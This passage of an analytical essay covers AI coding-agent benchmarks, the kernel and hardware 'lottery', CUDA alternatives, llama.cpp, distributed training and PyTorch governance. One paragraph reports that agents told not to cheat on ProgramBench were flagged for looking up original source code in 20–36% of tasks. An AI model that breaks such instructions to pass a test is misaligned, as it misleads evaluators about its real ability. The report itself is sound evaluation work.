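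Progress on such tasks has been fast. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex programs. The 19-day run was a single attempt that cost $2,600. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in June 2026, so current models may do better.

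A similar test gave a much less impressive result. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg. As in MirrorCode, the agents could run the original program and read its documentation but not its source code. No model fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

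Money and feedback probably explain much of the difference. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench, compared with $251 for gotree in MirrorCode. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps, but the model made only 93 calls on average and usually stopped long before the limit. It also never saw any of the tests. In MirrorCode, an agent can check its work against the visible tests repeatedly, which gives it a good idea of what is still missing. ProgramBench may be a fair guide to what happens when someone asks an agent for a copy and accepts the first attempt, but a company that badly wanted a substitute would spend more and write its own tests.

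Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with internet access and told the models not to cheat. Automated judges flagged cheating in 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are unreliable. The result still fits the contrast with Bun, since copying or translating published code is much easier than working out what hidden code must do.

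Both benchmarks may make hidden code look easier to rebuild than it is, because their programs are open source and the models were probably trained on some of the originals. Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation did not dominate its results, but Epoch AI could not rule out some effect. A frontier laboratory's private training library would be harder still to rebuild, because outsiders can't run it to see how it behaves. At best they have a paper describing it and the performance figures the laboratory chooses to publish.

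How far agents shorten L also depends on how easily someone can check their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that agents are best at large programming jobs that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed 50% of the time on some such jobs that would take people years. For a 90% success rate, it puts the limit closer to hours or days of human work. A 50% success rate is enough when the output is easy to check, because someone can run the agent several times and keep a version that works.

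A kernel fits this description well, because the agent can compare its output with that of a slow, simple version and then time the kernel, all on one processor. In an early evaluation of AI agents on research engineering, one agent wrote a faster Triton kernel than any of the participating human experts. Distributed-training software is much harder to check, since some faults appear only on thousands of processors or after weeks of training. L has therefore probably fallen most for kernels and for ports of existing libraries to new hardware, and least for the systems that manage the largest training runs.

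A program can pass its tests and still not fully replace an established library. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that working code often wasn't ready to use because its tests, formatting or general quality were poor. Those agents dated from early 2025, and the Bun case suggests that an expert with good checks can now get much better results. But Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that agents still tended to put a whole program into one file, which makes it harder for others to maintain. A library like vLLM also changes constantly, so a copy made by agents would fall behind unless somebody kept updating it.

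If agents cut L in the small case from 12 months to one, the direct gain falls from about five days to 11 hours. This will probably happen first at frontier laboratories, which can use their best models before anyone else and have the processors to test the results. Those laboratories also have the largest s, so the effect of a release on the frontier should shrink faster than its usefulness to everyone else. Agents save much less time when the missing piece is an idea, because L then includes the wait for someone to think of it.

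## How shared tools steer research and hardware

A library that brings frontier AI forward by only a few days can still affect what kind of AI people build. Researchers mostly try ideas that are easy to test with their existing tools. Engineers then write fast kernels for the ideas that many people use, which makes those ideas even easier to test. A new idea has to run on slow general-purpose code, so its early results come from small models and can make it look worse than it is.

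Suppose a new kind of layer needs 10% fewer operations than the standard one for the same accuracy, but each operation takes five times as long because nobody has written a kernel for it (both figures are invented). Training then takes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times as long. A researcher with a fixed budget of processor hours can give the new layer less than a quarter of the training the old one gets, and will probably conclude that the old one is better.

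### Capsule networks

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Google researchers Barham and Isard (2019) argue that engineers keep making five-year-old benchmarks run faster while making new ideas harder to explore. They ran into this problem with an unusual image classifier.

Their example is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017. Ordinary image networks detect features such as eyes and noses but are poor at tracking how the features are rotated and arranged. A capsule describes each feature with a small vector, whose length represents the chance that the feature is present and whose direction represents properties such as its angle. Each capsule i in one layer predicts the output of each capsule j in the next, and the network combines the predictions:

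ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, vⱼ = [|sⱼ|²/(1 + |sⱼ|²)] · sⱼ/|sⱼ|.

The last step, "squashing", keeps the vector's direction but shrinks its length to below 1, so a length of 5 becomes 0.96 and a length of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The network then raises the weight cᵢⱼ wherever a prediction agreed with the result, and repeats the calculation a few times.

Convolutional capsules are not hard to program, and they ran reasonably well on ordinary CPUs. The problem was running them on graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's own AI chips (TPUs), which almost all machine-learning research uses. Software for these chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, each of which requires data in a particular order. No kernel existed for convolutional capsules, which multiply small matrices at each position in the image instead of the single numbers that an ordinary convolution multiplies.

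Barham and Isard found that the easiest and fastest solution, in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, was to rearrange the data until existing operations could handle it. This copied and stored about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed. They also tried compilers that generate new kernels automatically. For a conventional convolution, the generated kernel was about eight times too slow even after an hour's search. In a better case, Facebook's Tensor Comprehensions compiler took about 17 minutes to beat a hand-written kernel. But a whole network needs many kernels, and a researcher may want to change the design several times a day. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, had used the same compiler to train a capsule network 2.2 times as fast, so at least some of the slowness came from the software.

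Fast kernels also affect the programming languages built on top of them. Researchers would find it easier to label the dimensions of their data "height" or "colour" than to remember their order. But the kernels require a fixed order, so a language with named dimensions is awkward to connect to them. And since no popular language works that way, kernel writers have little reason to support it.

It's unclear how much slow software harmed capsule networks, which may simply have been worse than conventional ones. The original paper reported a 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when the best conventional networks were below 4%. But thousands of people had spent years tuning conventional networks, and slow software discouraged anyone from doing the same for capsules.

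### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) names this problem and traces it further back. It defines a research idea as winning the hardware lottery when the idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Sara Hooker's main example in "The Hardware Lottery" is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the method of computing gradients that people still use, but most of the field took another two decades or more to accept deep networks as promising. CPUs handle instructions largely in sequence and move data through a narrow channel to memory, so they are very poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. The specialised machines of the 1980s were mostly built for logic programming. Progress came when researchers repurposed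 graphics processors that had been designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software also favoured the older approach, symbolic AI, which tries to capture knowledge in logical rules. Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, were good at expressing such rules. Neural networks were clumsy to write in either language, and most people working on them used lower-level languages such as C++.

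Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. A new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30–80 million, and the investment makes sense only if the chip's intended use will last more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimise for models that have already succeeded. Some of the bias she described has since disappeared. In 2020, chips and kernels poorly supported some ways of storing weights in fewer bits, but 8-bit arithmetic is now a selling point of AI processors. The technique had obvious commercial value, though, and a less obviously useful idea might have waited much longer for support.

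Hooker's history shows that unsuitable tools can delay a good idea for decades, but not how often this happens, because the examples are ideas now known to be good. Ideas that were permanently abandoned because the available tools didn't suit them look just like ideas that would have failed on any machine, and Hooker acknowledges that the counterfactual is hard to model.

### Moving code between processors

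The drawbacks of leaving the usual combination of framework and chip are easier to measure. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) ran more than 60 functions from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on an NVIDIA T4 and a Google TPU. Each sample included whichever of the framework's 20 most-used functions could be tested, plus five chosen at random from each tenth of the library, ranked by use. Most of the tests came from the frameworks' own test suites.

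| Framework | GPU: some tests failed | GPU: function didn't run | TPU: some tests failed | TPU: function didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's most-used functions failed at least in part, about the same as the 44% overall. Across the frameworks, functions usually failed because nobody had written the operation for that chip. Of the PyTorch functions that did work on the TPU, 81.4% were more than ten times slower than on the GPU. Sorting was about 6,000 times slower, though convolution took only 1.5 times as long. JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran 91.8% of its functions faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

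These figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. The 44% includes functions that failed only some of their tests, perhaps because the TPU lacks a high-precision number format that neural networks rarely need. The tests were also very short. A TPU program has to recompile when its input size changes, and that delay can dominate a test lasting milliseconds but would hardly matter in a month of training. Mince and colleagues tested PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, so their figures don't describe current support. Given these failures, though, a PyTorch user at the time would hesitate to try a TPU, since finding out which functions worked could take weeks.

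### What newer compilers made easier

Researchers can now get a fast kernel for an unusual idea with much less effort. Triton, a kernel language introduced in 2019, lets them describe the operations on a block of data and leaves the compiler to arrange the processor's threads and fast memory. PyTorch's torch.compile goes further by starting from ordinary PyTorch code. Its TorchDynamo component records the operations as a graph, and TorchInductor turns the graph into Triton code for a GPU or C++ for a CPU. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on more than 180 models in which torch.compile made training 1.41 times as fast on average and inference 2.27 times as fast.

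Attention remained hard to optimize because a good kernel has to fuse two matrix multiplications with a running softmax between them, and general compilers couldn't find that combination. FlashAttention made a few popular forms of attention very fast, but anyone using a different form had to accept slow code or write a kernel. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "software lottery". Combining variants made the problem worse, since five optional changes to attention allow 31 combinations.

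Their solution, FlexAttention, relies on the fact that most variants change only the scores:

output = softmax(modify(QKᵀ/√d))V.

With FlexAttention, the user writes the "modify" function in a line or two of Python, and torch.compile inserts it into a hand-written kernel. For example, to make each token attend only to the previous 256, the user writes the condition that the distance between two tokens is between 0 and 256. FlexAttention skips blocks of scores that the condition rules out. In a text of 32,768 tokens, this leaves less than 2% of the scores that ordinary causal attention needs. On variants that FlashAttention-2 also supports, Dong and colleagues measured between 0.68 and 1.43 times its speed, so the added flexibility reduced speed by at most about a third.

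FlexAttention still works only for attention variants that fit its formula. Differential attention, which subtracts one attention output from another to reduce noise, doesn't fit, and neither do some of the attention variants in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. To get around this restriction, Flashlight searches ordinary PyTorch code for operations it can merge into a single kernel. On AlphaFold's gated attention, it was more than five times as fast as the existing code, which shortened the program's total running time by 6–9%.

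These tools have mostly made it easier to try new kinds of attention, and they help less with replacing it. An alternative can still succeed if its inventors can write kernels themselves. Mamba, a 2023 design that processes text without attention, came with a custom GPU kernel, and one of its two inventors was Tri Dao, who had led the work on FlashAttention. Few people with an unusual idea about learning can also write kernels, though coding agents that write them may soon help more than any compiler.

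### Did good tools entrench deep learning?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that good software attracts researchers to deep learning for reasons that have little to do with the field's scientific merit. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning. A planner is given the current situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

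A web search usually solves a PyTorch problem, because tens of thousands of posts discuss such problems. Installing the automated planner Fast Downward in 2022 meant unpacking a compressed archive and configuring it by hand. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell could not find answers through a web search for most of the faults they looked up, and had to use the project's own forum. They attribute the difference to PyTorch's team of full-time engineers. Hiring adds to the difference, because companies adopt the technology with reliable tools and then advertise for people who know it. The job site Indeed listed more than 15,000 jobs mentioning deep learning, 40 mentioning probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs), and eight mentioning automated planning.

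The comparison shows that the tools differ enormously in convenience, but not that convenience drew people away from planning. The interviews give better evidence for a smaller claim, that slight differences in convenience moved people from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Those people could keep working on the same problem, whereas moving from planning to deep learning usually means giving up the problem as well. Engineers who need proof that flight software is free of certain bugs, for example, still use theorem provers because a neural network can't provide that guarantee. The job figures could equally be a result of deep learning's success.

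Another explanation for deep learning's success is that it produced better results, and the order of events supports this. In 2012, AlexNet, which used hand-written GPU code, had an error rate of about 15% in the main image-recognition contest, against 26% for the runner-up. TensorFlow and PyTorch came years later, so they can't explain the breakthrough. Hooker's history also supports this explanation, since symbolic AI had better programming languages for decades and still lost its lead.

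But the two explanations overlap, because a method's results depend on how much training it gets, which depends on how well it suits the chips. Comparing methods by the number of operations they use rather than by hours removes part of the overlap, since a bad kernel wastes time without adding many operations. Transformers still beat recurrent networks on that measure, so their speed on GPUs isn't the only reason for their success. But the measure doesn't remove the benefit of years of tuning by a large community. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that nobody can easily tell how the alternatives would have done with similar resources. Most likely, deep learning took the lead because of its results, and its tools have since widened that lead. The entrenchment argument seems stronger for rival designs within deep learning, where switching is easy enough that a missing kernel can decide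 which design researchers choose.

They also made forecasts about the tools, including a 75% chance that PyTorch and JAX would be among the top three frameworks outside China in January 2027, as measured by Papers with Code. Meta closed that site in July 2025, so nobody can check the forecast as written, but it looks correct in substance. PyTorch dominates research, and Google trains its Gemini models with JAX. The forecast was also fairly safe, because TensorFlow was the only other large framework outside China.

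Their forecast for ONNX, a format for passing models between frameworks and compilers, was less successful. They gave it a 70% chance of becoming the dominant intermediate representation. Developers do use ONNX to run finished models on many kinds of device, but the forecast looks wrong for large language models, because torch.compile uses PyTorch's own graph format and then Triton, and JAX uses formats connected with Google's XLA compiler. A neutral format would have made it easier to combine any framework with any chip. Instead, each framework developed its own route to the hardware, so chip makers have to support several.

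### CUDA and the alternatives to Nvidia

Most of those routes work best on Nvidia's processors. CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is free to use but proprietary, and it officially runs only on Nvidia's chips. Every fast CUDA kernel that a university or company publishes makes those chips more useful, whether or not Nvidia paid for the work.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes uneven hardware support in llama.cpp, an open inference engine for personal computers. Its code for Nvidia's CUDA platform had received about 800 accepted sets of changes by March 2026, compared with about 420 for Apple's chips, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA code. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity.

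Poor utilisation can cancel out the lower price of a rival's chip. For example, a rival chip might match the peak speed of Nvidia's at 70% of the price. If mature kernels reach 40% utilisation on Nvidia's chip and the rival's software reaches only 25%, the relative costs of the same amount of computation are 1/0.40 = 2.5 and 0.70/0.25 = 2.8, so the rival's chip is 12% more expensive to use. The customer also has to pay engineers to move the code.

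PyTorch reduces this disadvantage because model code written in it doesn't have to specify a particular chip. A chip maker can write a "backend" that carries out PyTorch's operations on its own hardware, and most of the model's code stays the same. AMD's version imitates CUDA so closely that many PyTorch programs run on its chips without changes. Huawei supplies a plug-in for its Ascend processors. Google has supported PyTorch on TPUs for years through XLA, but Mince and colleagues found that it didn't work well. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to fix this.

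Backends help least with the newest and fastest code. FlashAttention-4 is built around the strengths and bottlenecks of Nvidia's B200, so another chip maker has to design its own version. Triton helps because its compiler can also produce code for AMD's processors, though a kernel tuned for one chip may still be slow on another. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads often take a shortcut. Lee and colleagues found that both contribute thin layers of code to llama.cpp that replace CUDA's commands with their own equivalents. This gets their chips working quickly, but they have to follow an interface that Nvidia defines.

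Chinese developers have a stronger reason to leave CUDA. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China. A Chinese laboratory can still download the same open-source software as an American one, including PyTorch and vLLM, but can't freely buy the chips on which it runs best. DeepSeek first responded by writing very efficient code for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between processors to comply with the original rules.

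The other response is to use domestic chips, and open software makes this much more practical. Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, but most of the world's models and researchers use PyTorch, so supporting PyTorch gives users of Huawei's Ascend chips access to work that nobody would have rewritten for them. In August 2025 Huawei also announced that it would open-source CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. That year it reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend processors at 30% utilisation. This is respectable for a model of this type, but Huawei's own engineers did the work, and other companies may do less well. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia for training while still using Ascend for inference.

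Inference is easier than training to move to different chips because it uses fewer kinds of operation and doesn't need thousands of processors running together for weeks. Export controls therefore probably slow Chinese training in the short term but also encourage the development of software that would make the controls matter less. Without the controls, few Chinese companies would have had a good reason to put up with the early faults of Ascend chips. If these companies add their fixes to public code, they will also help others who use those chips.

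### Running models on personal computers

llama.cpp also shows how far a release can change where AI runs. Meta's official code for LLaMA, an open-weight model from February 2023, used PyTorch and CUDA and assumed an expensive Nvidia card. Within weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written a C++ program that ran the model on an ordinary CPU.

llama.cpp can run large language models on a laptop mainly because it stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, with some loss of quality. The smaller model fits in a laptop's memory and runs faster because the processor has less to read for each token. If the memory delivers 100 GB per second, the maximum speed rises from about 7 tokens per second to about 28. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 hardware backends and 104 model families, and popular desktop programs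 such as Ollama and LM Studio relied on it.

People who use the software can keep their data on their own computers, pay no fee per token and carry on if a cloud provider closes their account. Lee and colleagues argue that these users still depend on a small number of firms in less obvious ways. Across 7,681 accepted sets of changes, they found that individual contributors' share fell from about 65% in the project's first months to about 30% in 2026, as companies and the core team did more of the work. The companies that make the models contributed little: among the 69 model families with at least five sets of changes, the typical model's owner had contributed none.

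In February 2026, Gerganov and llama.cpp's core team became employees of Hugging Face. Most people find open models on the company's website, and llama.cpp can download them directly from there. Hugging Face's conventions also determine how llama.cpp's scripts convert models. Nvidia has gained influence over llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, an open standard that works on many makers' graphics processors and is supposedly a neutral alternative to CUDA. By 2026, Nvidia's engineers were writing about half of the changes to that code. One change added support for a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other makers' hardware could follow.

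"Capture" in the paper's title seems a little strong. The number of contributions measures work, and doing most of the work doesn't by itself let anyone stop others from using the software. llama.cpp still has the permissive MIT licence, and anyone can copy the program or host model files elsewhere. People who have already downloaded both can run them offline. Users depend on the core team for future maintenance, because someone has to add support for each new model. If Hugging Face stopped paying the team, volunteers would have trouble keeping up.

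### Training across distant sites

Open software has also started to make training less dependent on a single location. In ordinary data parallelism, the processors training a 10-billion-parameter model exchange about 40 GB of 4-byte gradients after every step, which would take more than five minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Large training runs have therefore needed thousands of processors in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links.

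In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that the exchanges can be much rarer. Each of K sites starts with the same weights θ, trains alone for several hundred steps, and reaches its own weights θₖ. The sites then share only their total changes and move to a new common starting point:

θ ← θ − η · (1/K) Σₖ(θ − θₖ).

The full method also adds momentum to this update. With eight groups of processors, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so using many more sites or exchanging much less often can make each update less useful.

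The start-up Prime Intellect published an open implementation and used it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 processors across three continents. The sites exchanged changes every 100 steps and compressed each number to one byte, which cut communication by a factor of about 400. Over the same one-gigabit connection, an exchange would take 80 seconds, or less than a second per training step. Each site still needed a machine with eight H100s, so small data centres can work together this way, but home computers can't.

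Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of GPT-3's total. That is far too little to concern regulators, but training across linked sites weakens rules based on the size of individual data centres. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s. Ten linked sites with 20,000 H100s each would have had twice that capacity without triggering the requirement.

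Rules based on a model's total computation don't have this gap, because they apply wherever the processors are. The same order also covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. But authorities still have to detect unreported training runs. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Spread over 30 sites, that is fewer than 100 processors at each, too few to stand out from the outside. Performing 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take nearly 1,000 processors at each site, and somebody would have to buy or rent almost 29,000 in total. Records of chip sales and cloud rentals would therefore be a better way to find such a run than a search for unusually large buildings.

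## Who pays for the shared tools and who controls them

Nvidia influences a supposedly neutral part of llama.cpp because it pays engineers to work on it. Much of the most widely used machine-learning software depends even more on a single company, which employs most of its developers and gives the software to everyone, including rivals. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied three such projects: Google's TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers, and PyTorch up to September 2022, when Meta handed it to a foundation. In each, the host company made roughly 80% of the commits (saved sets of code changes) and outside companies made about 20%.

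### Why companies give software away

Google began the work behind TensorFlow in 2011 for its own research and products, so it would have had to pay for most of the software even without publishing it. Publishing it meant that students who learned TensorFlow at university could start work at Google without learning a new framework, and that outsiders could report faults and add features. Meta had similar reasons for publishing PyTorch. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that its popularity had "been very valuable for us", because Meta can easily adopt outside research that already runs on PyTorch.

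Some evidence suggests that companies benefit financially from working with outsiders. In a 2025 study by Dilan Aksoy-Yurdagul, companies that worked with open-source communities got more revenue from their research spending within three years, according to ESCP Business School's summary, *New ESCP research reveals that collaborating with users isn't just good practice*. But well-run companies may be more likely both to work with these communities and to earn more from their research, and a business school's summary of its own research is not a neutral source.

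A company can also profit from free software by selling something that people use with it. If a customer with $1 million for an AI project doesn't have to spend an expected $200,000 on software, it can spend that money on processors instead. Nvidia therefore gains from almost any free library that runs well on its chips, and Google gains when a free framework brings customers to its cloud. Meta sells neither chips nor cloud computing, but it uses PyTorch in the systems behind its advertising-funded social networks. Sharing PyTorch also gives little help to Meta's direct competitors. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, found that only two of the companies contributing to PyTorch competed with Meta in advertising or social media. ByteDance made eight commits in three and a half years, and Google worked almost entirely on making PyTorch run on its own chips.

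Influence over standards is harder to value. If most researchers write their models in a company's framework, new ideas come as code that suits its systems, and chip makers have to support the framework. A leaked Google memo from 2023 urged the company to "own the ecosystem" and let open-source developers do the work. Rivals sometimes share a standard so that neither owns it, as Facebook and Microsoft did when they released ONNX together in 2017.

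Hugging Face, a start-up, had no advertising or chip business to pay for its Transformers library. The library brings people to the company's website, which offers paid accounts, hosting and computing. Free software can also make a start-up more attractive to buyers. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) found that American software start-ups active on GitHub were more likely to be acquired or to go public, especially if they also held patents. This may be because better start-ups publish more code, but the patent result suggests that giving away code works best for a firm that keeps exclusive rights to other technology.

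*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Individual developers often proposed the donation and then persuaded their employers. By giving up sole control, the companies hoped to attract outside contributors, lower development costs and influence standards.

### What investors think a release is worth

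Rock found that the release of TensorFlow raised the value of firms with AI staff, but he left out Google, so his study can't show what a release is worth to the company that releases the software. Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, estimated that value for American listed companies. They matched about 1,300 companies with their public projects on GitHub and looked at how each company's shares moved when a project became public. The average project was worth $842,000 to its owner and the total was nearly $25 billion, which implies a sample of just under 30,000 projects. A 2025 version of the study puts the average at $849,000 and also finds a modest benefit to peer companies.

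Economists originally developed this approach for patents. In simplified form,

value = E[v | R] · M/n,

where R is the company's return around the release after subtracting the market's, v is the part of that return due to the release, M is the company's market value, and n is the number of projects it released at the same time. E[v | R] is the best estimate of v given R, since most of the movement has other causes.

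The value of a single release is too small to detect in a large company's share price. For a company worth $500 billion, $842,000 is about 0.00017% of its value, while an ordinary daily movement of 1% is $5 billion, nearly 6,000 times as much. The average depends on combining thousands of releases and on assumptions about how value and noise are distributed. The standard version of the method also assumes that no release has negative value, which guarantees a positive average. Investors also may not notice a new GitHub page, or may be reacting to a product announced on the same day.

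The comparisons between projects may be more reliable than the dollar figure. Emery and colleagues found that projects were generally less valuable to their owners if they had fully permissive licences or came from firms facing more competition. Both results make sense, because a rival can make more use of code that comes with few conditions. But an average across 30,000 projects, many of them small, is weak evidence about PyTorch or TensorFlow. The share-price reaction also excludes what a company has already spent writing the code, so $842,000 is not the profit from developing a project and giving it away.

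Even so, the estimate fits the other evidence that publishing usually serves the company's interests. Companies with public projects make up 18% of listed American firms but 68% of the stock market's value, so publishing is normal among the largest firms.

### Access rights and control rights

An open-source project can give everyone full access rights, the freedoms granted by its licence, while one company keeps all the control rights. Control rights are the power to decide which changes go into the main version, which chips it supports, which old features are removed, and sometimes which licence applies to the next release.

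Outsiders can escape that control by starting a fork of the code. The threat of a fork is credible only if enough people will maintain it and enough users will move to it. Redis, a widely used open-source database, is an example from outside machine learning. In March 2024 the company behind it put new versions under more restrictive licences. Within days, developers backed by Amazon, Google and others started a fork called Valkey from the last open-source version. Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025. A small laboratory that disliked a change to PyTorch could legally fork it, but could not keep up with its thousands of changes a month.

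Before September 2022, Meta had an unusual amount of control over PyTorch. Its products ran on the newest version of the code, and the public copy on GitHub mirrored an internal one. Outsiders could propose changes, but only Meta employees could merge them. Meta's managers also had the final say on the project's direction, although the technical leaders tried to settle disputes by reasoned argument.

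Meta then transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its governing board, and others followed. The licence stayed the same, so the transfer changed who controlled PyTorch but not who could use it. The transfer is therefore a useful test of whether control matters to companies that can already use the code for free.

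### The hold-up problem

Suppose a chip maker could spend $10 million on making PyTorch run well on its new processor, and would earn $16 million in extra profit if PyTorch kept supporting the work. Let q be the probability that the company in charge later drops the support or makes a change that breaks it. The expected gain in millions of dollars is then

(1 − q) × 16 − 10,

which is positive only if q is below 37.5%. (The figures are invented.) Once the chip maker has spent the money, the company in charge can also demand something in return for continued support, such as cheaper chips. Nobody can write a contract covering every future technical decision in a project that changes daily. The chip maker may therefore decide not to invest, even though the work would benefit both companies. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

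Application developers are much less at risk from the company that controls PyTorch than chip makers are. Their programs call PyTorch's public functions, which the company can't easily change without breaking its own programs too. If a new version doesn't suit them, they can keep using the old one for a while. Chip makers have to fit their code into PyTorch's inner workings, which change more often, and their customers want the latest version.

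If hold-up had been discouraging outside companies, Meta's departure should have drawn in chip makers more than application developers and cloud providers. Yue and Nagle tested this with PyTorch's contribution records from April 2020 to September 2023.

### What changed when Meta gave up control

The records cover 4,138 contributors. Yue and Nagle identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and found 1,402 people from Meta, 265 from outside chip makers and 304 from other outside companies. They counted Google and IBM as chip makers. They recorded whether each person made at least one commit in each month.

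They compared three periods: before April 2022, when a few companies may have begun to hear of the plan privately; from April to September 2022; and after the announcement. The main comparison is a difference-in-differences regression like Rock's, which subtracts the change among contributors with no known company from the change among company employees. Their coefficients imply these average shares of contributors active in a given month:

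| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April–September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Outside chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |

Yue and Nagle put the rise among outside companies at about 25%, dividing the increase by the later level. The more usual method, dividing by the earlier level, gives about 35%. The rise relative to unaffiliated contributors was statistically significant during the transition but not after the announcement, so the overall figure is weak evidence by itself.

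The difference between types of company is much clearer. Participation by chip makers roughly doubled, while participation by other outside companies fell slightly. The hold-up explanation predicts this difference, and a general rise in enthusiasm for PyTorch would not account for it.

ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and could have made chip makers more interested in AI software of every kind. To check this, Yue and Nagle repeated the comparison with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers' participation there did not rise significantly relative to that of other companies. Chip makers also did not seem to be filling gaps that Meta had left. Their commits tended to rise and fall with Meta's in the 103 parts of PyTorch's code where the two could be compared.

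Meta's participation in PyTorch rose during the transition and then fell back sharply. Several of its regular contributors stopped just before the announcement. After the transition, its participation was about the same as in the whole period before, but significantly lower than in the part of that period starting in April 2021. Meta chose the timing, so the fall may reflect other plans rather than the loss of control. But a company that gives up control has less reason to pay for the work. The total number of active contributors barely increased. Because Meta has made about 71% of all PyTorch commits, even a moderate fall in its contributions could outweigh a large rise in everyone else's.

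The study has a few weaknesses. It examines a single event, and chip makers' participation started rising in April 2022, before the public knew about the change. Some may have heard privately, but nobody has a record of which companies knew. Chip makers outside the original board increased their participation more than those on it, although they seem least likely to have had advance notice. Product schedules could explain part of the increase. Apple, for example, introduced PyTorch training on its own graphics processors in May 2022.

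Another weakness in the evidence is that the foundation gained technical control only of PyTorch's main code repository, not of the 70 or so related ones. When Yue and Nagle looked at the main repository alone, the extra rise among chip makers was smaller and significant only at the 10% level, and the number of commits showed no significant extra rise. Their argument that outsiders saw the whole project as changing hands is plausible, but the evidence for the hold-up explanation is good, not conclusive.

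Unlike other chip makers, Nvidia contributed less after the change. It had long been one of the largest outside contributors, and until March 2021 its graphics processors were the only ones with full official support. PyTorch's users already depended on CUDA, so Meta could hardly have dropped support for Nvidia's chips. Yue and Nagle speculate that Nvidia had never faced much risk of hold-up, or that sharing power with its competitors made further investment less attractive.

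The transfer also left Meta with a good deal of practical control, since power over a project depends on who employs its experts as well as on its charter. The board handles business matters and broad strategy, while the existing maintainers still make daily technical decisions. In July 2024, nearly two years after the handover, only Meta employees could finish merging a change.

vLLM and DeepSpeed joined PyTorch at the foundation in 2025. This gives their users some protection against a single owner changing the rules, but each project still depends on companies to pay its engineers.

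### New owners in 2025 and 2026

Control can also change hands when someone buys the company that employs the maintainers. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web (2026). The purchase includes Transformers and the Hugging Face website, and Hugging Face also employs llama.cpp's core team.

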